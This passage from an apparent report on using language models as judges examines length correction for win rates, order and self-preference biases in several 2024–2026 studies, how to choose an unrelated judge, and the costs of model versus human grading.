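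- **Question:** (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, where γₓ represents how difficult the question is for the baseline and the ψ values allow that difficulty to affect models differently.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Collect the judge's preferences for every model on the leaderboard.
2. Estimate the difficulty of each question once, from all the models together.
3. Keep those difficulties fixed and estimate the other weights separately for each model, so that a new entry does not change the scores of older ones.
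4. Set the length term to zero, predict the preference on every question again, and average the results.

The fitting also slightly penalizes large length weights, so that the model term explains as much as it can and length explains only the rest. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline scores 50% against itself and the scores of two models against each other add up to 100%.

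In an invented example with two questions, the model is somewhat weaker than the baseline but writes longer answers, and its length weight φ is 1.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length difference, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Length term | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Question term | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sum of the three terms | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| Predicted preference for the model | 69.1% | 44.1% |
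| Sum without the length term | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Predicted preference at equal length | 47.5% | 33.2% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, with an ordinary win rate of 56.6% (the average of 69.1% and 44.1%), but it loses at equal length, where the average is 40.3%.

The correction had effects of this size on the real leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of the open model Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-4's corrected score.

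Dubois and colleagues compared the leaderboard with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction. With so few models, the evidence for an improvement falls a little short of the usual standard (*p* = 0.07), but the uncorrected correlation left little room for a larger one.

### When length is a sign of quality

Answers are often longer because they contain more information, so correcting for length can penalise the better answer. Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview, for example, may reasonably prefer eight useful suggestions to three.

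Dubois and colleagues reply that a model can influence the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. They want to measure only the direct influence. They acknowledge that this assumes the user wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. Their practical defence is a comparison with Chatbot Arena, where voters could reward length as much as they liked. Even so, the judge's ranking came closer to the voters' ranking once the length effect was removed. If the judge had valued the extra material about as much as people did, removing the effect should have made the match worse.

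I think that is a good argument for correcting the leaderboard as a whole, but we can't use it to decide whether a particular long answer deserved to win.

The correction is also incomplete. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between brief and detailed answers, but the June 2023 GPT-4's still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%, barely narrower in percentage points than before the correction. Its brief answers may have left out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one small model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on its target length. The paper argues that many questions don't imply a right length, and that a test should state one in the question.

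Soumik separated length from content more directly, with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, the longer answer expanded the shorter one to about 2.8 times its length and was meant to add no new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that rates content rather than length should rate the expansions no higher than the originals, but should rate the complete answers above the cut ones.

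Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. On the expansions, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. So three judges favoured filler as well as real completeness. The two negative scores are small for a set of 50 pairs. A reader might also find some of the added elaboration helpful, even without new facts.

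### Order bias in newer judges

Position bias has shrunk in many newer models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same swap test to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. To separate the effect of order from random variation, they also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed without a swap. After this subtraction, the swap changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, and at most 6 for any of the newer ones.

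The improvement is uneven. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split, but the small open model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when given the same prompts again, so repeating a prompt would not have revealed the bias. Most judges changed more of their verdicts after a swap when the questions were harder. The median share that changed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

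Soumik concluded that position bias is now negligible, but tested it with pairs of identical answers. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had passed that test but failed badly when the answers were similar rather than identical. Long answers also remain difficult to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset by choosing the same position after the two answers were swapped.

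The cheap decision-only judges are more sensitive to order than the 2026 language models that write an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found position bias in all eight decision-only judges they tested, with up to 24 extra changed verdicts per 100. Because these judges return probabilities, an evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and average the two results, which removes the bias by construction at twice the cost. Averaging changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

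### Length bias in newer judges

Recent studies disagree about length, partly because they measure different things. When Lukassen and colleagues padded existing answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padding, but all five 2026 judges penalized it, often rejecting an answer they had preferred before it was padded. Some of this penalty may be fair, since the better answer in these pairs was better mainly because it was clearer, and padding can reduce clarity.

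*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead used the natural differences between answers from different models. Its 12 judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, also found a stronger length preference in model judges (17.3%) than in people (12.9%). Judges and people share most of the preference for longer answers, so if people are the standard, only the difference between the two figures in each study counts as the judges' bias.

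In the *PRIMEAPE* data, the difference between how often judges and people chose the longer answer depended on the task. It was 6.5 points when they assessed how natural an answer sounded, but only 1.4 points for relevance. For overall quality, it disappeared when the two lengths were within 25% of each other and reached 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. The difference was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but slightly negative in Hindi (−2.8) and Yoruba (−0.7), where judges chose the longer answer less often than people did. These two results are weak evidence of a reversal, since both rose to about zero when Mikhailov and colleagues excluded three judges that often gave unusable replies. They also caution that longer answers differ in content, so the comparison does not isolate length.

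Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because a judge that usually agrees with people should share at least some of their preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues warn against applying the result beyond the single prompt and measure they used.

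## Controlled tests of preference for a judge's own answers

Self-preference means that a judge favours its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues saw a first sign of it in 2023. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and for Claude-v1 the difference was 25%. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited and the differences too small to tell whether the bias was real.

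GPT-4's answers were the best in that test, so a good judge should have picked them most of the time. More data of the same kind would therefore not have shown whether GPT-4 was biased toward its own answers. An experimenter can test for position bias by swapping the order of two answers without changing their wording, but changing the author normally changes the answer too. Researchers have had to find other ways to separate authorship from quality, and their results depend heavily on the method.

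### Recognising and favouring one's own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarise the same articles.

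Each model then judged pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. The researchers asked which summary the judge had written, to measure self-recognition, and which was better, to measure self-preference. They averaged the probability that the judge gave to each option over both orders of the pair. They also showed the judge one summary at a time and asked it to say yes or no to having written it and to score its quality from 1 to 5. "Recognition" here means only a score on this task, and Panickssery and colleagues don't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

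GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When shown only one summary, it was the only model that did noticeably better than chance, and it very rarely identified any text as its own, even text it had written. The ability may depend on the task. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier test with ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-4 picked out its own less than half the time.

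In the pairwise test, the self-preference scores of any two models added up to more than 1. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would give its own summary 30%. If it gives 50% instead, the two scores add up to 1.2, and a difference in quality can't explain the extra 0.2. A difference in taste could, because each model may write the kind of summary it rates highly. Swapping the order of the summaries also changed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so Llama 2's self-preference score reflects small shifts in probability rather than firm choices.

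The researchers then changed how well the judges recognised their own work. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained the finished models further) on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labelled with the correct author. Both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time on articles they had not seen. Self-preference rose with recognition, roughly along a straight line, even when the training articles came from one collection and the test articles from the other. As a check, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and the results for these copies fell on the same line.

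Panickssery and colleagues say this supports the idea that recognition causes self-preference but doesn't prove it. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that training had improved the summaries, because judges slightly preferred those written before it.

The format of the questions allows another explanation. Both tasks show two summaries of an article and ask for the answer "1" or "2", so a model that has just been trained to reply with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. That would produce the straight line without telling us much about an untrained judge. Before any training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written an XSUM summary already had a correlation of 0.41 with its confidence that the summary was better. But a judge might also say it wrote a summary because the summary looks good, and the study had no independent ratings of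 quality to check this.

### Preference for familiar text

A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them if it simply favours text that it finds predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model. For a text of *n* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading everything before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

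If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it because it usually writes tokens to which it gives a high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation with votes from Chatbot Arena. They calculated each answer's perplexity, which is lower for more familiar text, under six open models and compared the models' verdicts with the human votes. Most of the models favoured the more familiar answer, and four did so more strongly than people. Four of the six judged their own answers much like other models' answers of similar perplexity, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship.

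Wataoka and colleagues could not run this test on GPT-4 because they had no access to its perplexity values, but they measured its self-preference from its agreement with human voters. When the voter preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When the voter preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed in 118 of 278 (42.5%). They take the difference, 0.520, as the size of the bias, the largest among eight models.

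That figure overstates the bias, because each comparison has only one voter. If most people preferred GPT-4's answer to every question, a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with every voter who chose GPT-4's answer and with no voter who didn't, so it would get the maximum bias score of 1. In these comparisons, GPT-4 chose its own answer 89.9% of the time and people chose it 87.6% of the time, a difference of only 2.3 points.

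One example from the paper may illustrate the bias. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that a language model can't see physical objects. When the two models judged the answers, each preferred its own, and the voter preferred GPT-3.5's.

### Comparing two wrong answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and counted only the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one, it can't be because its answer was better.

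It may still have done so for a reason unrelated to authorship. Like GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a model that can't answer a question may also judge it badly, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a comparison. They took another model that had also failed the question and asked the judge to compare that model's wrong answer with the same better answer. For a question *x*, the self-preference is:

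Δ(*x*) = *s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(other model's wrong answer)

Here *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the better one. The final measure is the average of Δ over all questions that both models failed. If several other models failed a question, the researchers averaged the judge's votes for their answers. An invented example with three questions shows the calculation.

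| Judge's vote for | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own wrong answer | 70% | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Another model's wrong answer | 60% | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Difference, in points | 10 | −5 | 10 | 5 |

The judge assigns its own wrong answers a 45% chance of being better. The comparison shows that 40 of those percentage points come from ordinary judging errors and 5 from self-preference. Without it, a researcher would report only the 45% figure.

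Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, covering 54 combinations of judge and question set. They had no answer key for open-ended questions, so they used other models to decide which answer was better. For several sets they reused the verdicts of *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used the majority vote of three outside models as its standard.

The paper's detailed results show that the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured bias across 50 of the 54 combinations, leaving out the four of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries. With those four included, the average is 93.5%. The 89.6% is the paper's best-known figure, but the abstract can be read as saying that this share of the bias survived the control. In the 50 combinations, judges gave their own wrong answers an average vote of 38.8%, only 4.8 points more than they gave other models' wrong answers.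 Still, the difference remained significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations.

Judges also differed widely around the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and other models' wrong answers almost the same. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Qwen2.5 72B, another large open model, kept a 20-point difference on mathematics. Larger models generally kept more of the bias, which is a problem for evaluators because they usually choose a large model as judge.

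GPT-4 showed the reverse of self-preference here. On CNN/DailyMail, it gave its own news summaries 49.2% when they were the worse ones, but gave about 67% to other models' summaries that were also judged worse. The gap was wider on XSUM. This is good reason to doubt that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries, but weaker evidence that it was biased against them. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and slightly worse summaries were counted the same as much worse ones. The other summaries also came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so they may have been better than GPT-4's.

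### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval questions. The researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale, then counted how often each model chose its own answer whichever order the two answers appeared in. As a baseline, they counted how often a judge chose the same answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

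Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time. In pairs without its own answer, it chose a given answer in both orders 43.4% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 19.3% and 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the second figure removes general preferences for length or style. That claim seems too strong. The second figure is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, so subtracting it corrects for that consistency. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favour its own answers.

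The standard of equal quality also has limits. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66, and three human experts agreed with the resulting split into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time, on a sample chosen to be difficult. Asking the judge to compare the answers on five separate criteria, then taking the majority verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Labels of authorship

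Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story's events, characters, setting and style, and had each model choose 20 of them, 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections on four seven-point scales. No model had written any of the text, but their choices differed enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

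When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two scores. Individual judges still differed considerably, so an average near zero doesn't show that each was neutral.

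In a second experiment, the judges scored selections of similar quality, each labelled either as "your own selection" or as another language model's. Half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the scale, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges showed this effect. Compared with the unlabelled scores, the judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect on one of their two news collections, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference when the labels were swapped.

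### Criteria that a program can check

A judge using a rubric decides only whether an answer meets one criterion at a time, which may leave less room for bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check. Some were simple instructions from the IFEval benchmark, such as using no commas, and others were tests from LiveCodeBench that code must pass. The researchers counted how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

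On the simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and few were clearly different from 1. On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while several other judges were close to 1. GPT-5 graded 97% of the code tests correctly overall, so its ratio of 20 probably reflects a very low error rate on other models' code as much as a high error rate on its own.

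Models that write better code also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to find. To check for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often the 12 judges graded it correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in each of the two hardest groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its original ratio.

The researchers also applied the method to HealthBench, using the majority verdict of five models instead of a program. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude's. This comparison is close to Roytburg and colleagues', and here a clear bias remained. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Meta's two Llama 4 models were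 instead harder on their own answers.

Pombal and colleagues compared the two explanations from 2024, using nine open judges. For the code most familiar to a judge, the ratio was still 1.48, so low perplexity didn't account for all of the bias. They also asked each judge whether it had written a piece of code. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge correctly claimed and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to claim. That fits the idea that recognition matters, although a judge might also be more willing to claim code that it believes is correct.

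### Eight judges rank medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. All eight answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in the course of their work, and all eight then ranked the anonymous answers from best to worst. For each answer, the measure is:

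bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias is +2. The bias is positive only when a model ranks its own answers higher than the other judges do, however good those answers are.

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its size did not track the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers according to the panel, and its bias of 0.97 was well below that of either GPT model. As a judge, it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but the other judges usually ranked them first too.

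Part of the 1.22 comes from the other judges' bias toward their own answers. A judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes the others down, so the outside rankings of those answers are worse than they should be. Because the ranks in every list add up to the same total, this effect adds one seventh to the average. Without it, judges move their own answers up by an average of about 1.07 places.

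Removing the grading criteria from the prompt barely changed the bias. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation. The study can't show which rankings were right because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

Showing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a sample of 200 questions. The apparent conflict with the label experiment by Chae and colleagues may come from the different labels. Their label, "Your own selection", explicitly identified the judge as the claimed author, but a judge may not connect a product name such as GPT-5.6 Sol with itself.

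### Why the results differ

Each of these studies needed something to stand in for the true quality of an answer.

| Study | Stand-in for quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | One human vote per comparison | GPT-4 appears strongly biased |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Another model's wrong answer to the same question | Most of the measured bias disappears |
| Yang and colleagues | Equal scores from two outside judges | Eight models favour themselves, nine the reverse |
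| Chae and colleagues | Each model's scores across all judges | No average bias without labels |
| Pombal and colleagues | A program, or a vote of five models | Large for some judges on code, small on simple instructions |
| Ansari and colleagues | Ranks from seven other judges | All eight models favour themselves |

Results for the same model can vary between studies and tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge most biased against its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues. Pombal and colleagues found that it favoured its own answers on code, but found no clear bias in either direction on medical answers.

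Judges' preferences in style probably explain some of the disagreement. A model whose training rewarded short answers that begin with a warning will tend to write such answers and to rate them highly. Ansari and colleagues would count this as self-preference, because judges with other preferences would rank the same answers lower. Chae and colleagues excluded this effect by showing their judges no model-written text, and the average bias vanished. The results from Roytburg and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their control removed nearly 99% of the measured bias on mathematics, where style should matter least, but 79% on general AlpacaEval questions and 68% on a test of truthfulness.

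Stylistic preference is a poor explanation for the code results, because code either passes a test or fails it. More likely, the judge misses the same errors it made when writing the code. This is also the likelier reason Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with its own wrong answers on JudgeBench.

### Choosing an unrelated judge

A judge that moves its own answers up a place distorts a ranking of models, whether it does so because it recognises those answers, prefers their style or makes the same mistakes. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge that isn't one of the models being compared.

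The judge also should not be closely related to any model being compared. GPT-5 wrongly passed failed code from GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. In the medical study, judges placed their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did, although that average includes each judge's own answer. A judge from a different company may still be related, because developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour other models that behave like them. If every available judge is related to a model being compared, a panel drawn from several model families reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

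Evaluators should also hide the authors' names from the judge. This costs nothing and keeps the names from affecting its verdict, but it may not remove the judge's preference for its own answers, since the medical judges favoured theirs without seeing any names.

A judge related to one of the models being compared distorts some comparisons more than others. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline, so self-preference would lower the win rate of every other developer's model. The order of those models would change little if the penalty were about the same for all of them, but a model related to GPT-4 Turbo, or trained on its answers, would probably be penalized less. Self-preference is less of a problem when a developer compares two versions of one model, provided that both are equally similar to the judge.

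An unrelated judge still needs to be accurate. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, most of the votes that judges gave to their own wrong answers would have gone to any model's wrong answer. Replacing a strong related judge with a weak unrelated one could therefore add more errors than it removes. Before switching, an evaluator can have both judges grade a sample of answers with known verdicts, and check how often each is wrong and whether its mistakes favour its own model family.

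## Price lists and bills: what model grading costs

Companies that sell access to a model charge separately for the tokens it reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). The cost of one verdict is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens of instructions, question and answers (about 750 words) and writes 200 tokens of explanation and verdict, the input costs 3 cents and the output 1.2 cents, for a total of 4.2 cents.

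The table below applies the same calculation to larger jobs and to two current models. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, cost $8 and $40 per million tokens in late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for a comparable rival. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for its cheap model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Job | Verdicts | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
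|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 | $0.042 | $0.016 | $0.0002 |
| One model on MT-Bench | 160 | $6.72 | $2.56 | $0.03 |
| One model on a test the size of AlpacaEval | 805 | $33.81 | $12.88 | $0.16 |
| A million pairs, each in both orders | 2,000,000 | $84,000 | $32,000 | $400 |

MT-Bench takes 160 gradings because Zheng and colleagues had the judge score both turns of all 80 questions. The cost estimates are based on every verdict having the same length, so they probably understate the cost of comparing pairs, where the judge reads two answers.

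Scoring one chatbot on a small test was cheap even in 2023. Cost starts to matter when someone wants to grade every item in a large collection, such as a company's customer conversations. For a million pairs, the difference in cost between Astra and Luna is $31,600, which explains the interest in replacing a strong judge with a cheap one or using the cheap one as a first screen.

Grading costs calculated from list prices are only estimates. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the bill for a DeepSeek model came to $0.84 per 1,000 gradings, a third more than the $0.63 that the researchers' software estimated for the same requests.

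### Price history

OpenAI never cut the price of GPT-4 itself, and still listed it at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens in 2026, the model's last year. Evaluators who kept it as their judge so that new scores would be comparable with old ones therefore missed the savings from switching to newer, cheaper models.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example verdict, in cents |
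|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30.00 | $60.00 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 0.018 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Before 30 July 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | From 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.044 |
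| GPT-6 Luna | November 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.020 |

The 2025 prices come from the news report *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family, plus o3 and o4-mini*. The July cut comes from the post *Sol now costs over 20% less* on OpenAI's forum, and the September price comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The example verdict costs more than four times as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as it did with GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was a mid-priced model rather than the most capable of its time. The cheapest verdict costs about the same as it did in April 2025, but the models available at that price have improved.

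Output has also become more expensive relative to input. Output tokens cost twice as much as input tokens with GPT-4 and five times as much with Astra. In the example, the judge's 200 output tokens account for 29% of the cost of a GPT-4 verdict and half the cost of an Astra verdict.

### What multiplies the bill

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost. Worked examples in the prompt can add more. Zheng and colleagues used three to make GPT-4 more consistent, which quadrupled the cost of each call. In the example above, that would mean a prompt of 5,200 tokens instead of 1,000.

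Sampling several replies to one prompt can cost less than making the same number of separate calls, because a provider can charge for the prompt once and then only for each reply. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 questions, and counted the judge as right if it gave the one correct answer the highest score. Averaging eight scores per answer instead of using one raised accuracy by 9.8 points, from 71.7%, at five times the cost.

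Part of that gain comes from the scoring rule, which counted ties as errors. Averaging cut ties from 353 to 77, but breaking the original ties at random would have recovered some of the same points at no cost. Lail also found two cheaper improvements. Adding one sentence about what matters in the type of question raised accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost, and GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight samples, for 1.2 times the cost of single GPT-5.4 scores.

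Written reasoning can affect the cost more than any of these, because providers charge for it as output. If Astra writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its 200-token verdict, the example costs 9.6 cents instead of 1.6.

### Long agent transcripts

A judge that grades an agent may have to read a record of everything the agent did. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. The judge read each attempt in a single request and checked every step against a list of subgoals, which took an average of 144,566 input tokens per task. The original GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so it couldn't have read such a record.

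GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, cost $249.60 to grade one attempt at each of the 305 tasks, or 82 cents per attempt. That is 19 times the cost of the example GPT-4 verdict from 2023, although Sol's price per input token is less than a seventh of GPT-4's.

Most of the money went on reading, so reasoning added relatively little to this bill. With reasoning switched off, Sol still cost $188.99, and its agreement with people on which subgoals the agent had completed fell from 94.1% to 83.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its highest setting, reached 91.2% for $15.45. Luna was much worse than Sol at deciding whether an individual step had made progress, so it would be adequate for counting completed subgoals but not for diagnosing where an agent went wrong.

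The size of the requests also restricted the choice of judge. Attempts to use Claude, Gemini and open models failed because of limits on file size, number of images or text length. That left a GPT-5.6 model to grade agents, including some from its own family, which an evaluator would normally want to avoid.

Grading can cost more than the work being graded. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The judge checked each attempt against hundreds of criteria, making a separate call for every criterion and including the paper and the full rubric each time. Grading one attempt took about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, which cost $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $830 with o1. The agent's own run cost about $400. The o1 judge was barely better than the o3-mini judge, with an F1 score of 0.84 against expert labels,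 compared with 0.83.

Falling token prices need not lower the total bill, because evaluators now grade long transcripts instead of short answers, and use judges that reason first instead of judges that write a few sentences. They may also repeat each test, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one large comparison of agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000 for single runs and $320,000 for eight runs each. Most of that money would pay for the agents rather than the judges, but every extra run also needs grading.

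### What human graders cost

A person reading at 250 words a minute needs three minutes for the 750 words in the example. At $12 an hour, the rate that the recruitment site Prolific recommends, those three minutes cost 60 cents. In 2023, GPT-4's verdict cost 4.2 cents, or 8.4 cents in both orders, which is about a seventh as much as one human vote.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) makes a similar estimate for grading short written rationales. Three raters cost 60 cents per rationale, assuming each spends a minute on it, while a GPT-6 Astra judge costs about 1.7 cents, so the raters are 35 times as expensive. Much of that ratio comes from comparing three people with one model call; a single rater would cost about 12 times as much as the judge. The human figure leaves out recruitment and training.

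Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that cancer doctors can charge up to $500 an hour for labelling, and that some tasks take several hours. Starace and colleagues found that grading one PaperBench attempt took an expert tens of hours. Twenty hours at an assumed $50 an hour would cost $1,000, somewhat more than the $830 for o1 and about 15 times the $66 for o3-mini.

The human labels for *OSWorld-Pro* took more than 5,000 hours. Even at $12 an hour, that would be $60,000, or 240 times the bill for its most expensive model judge. But Wang and colleagues needed those labels to measure the judges' accuracy, so a model judge saves money on later grading, after somebody has paid people to check it.

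### Batching and sampling

An evaluation can usually wait a few hours, because no user needs an immediate reply. OpenAI charges half price when a customer submits requests as a batch and collects the results later. Judging the million pairs in both orders with Astra would then cost $16,000 instead of $32,000.

Grading a random sample can save much more. If an evaluator wants to know how often one model beats another, the margin of error on the win rate, at the usual 95% level, is at most:

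margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

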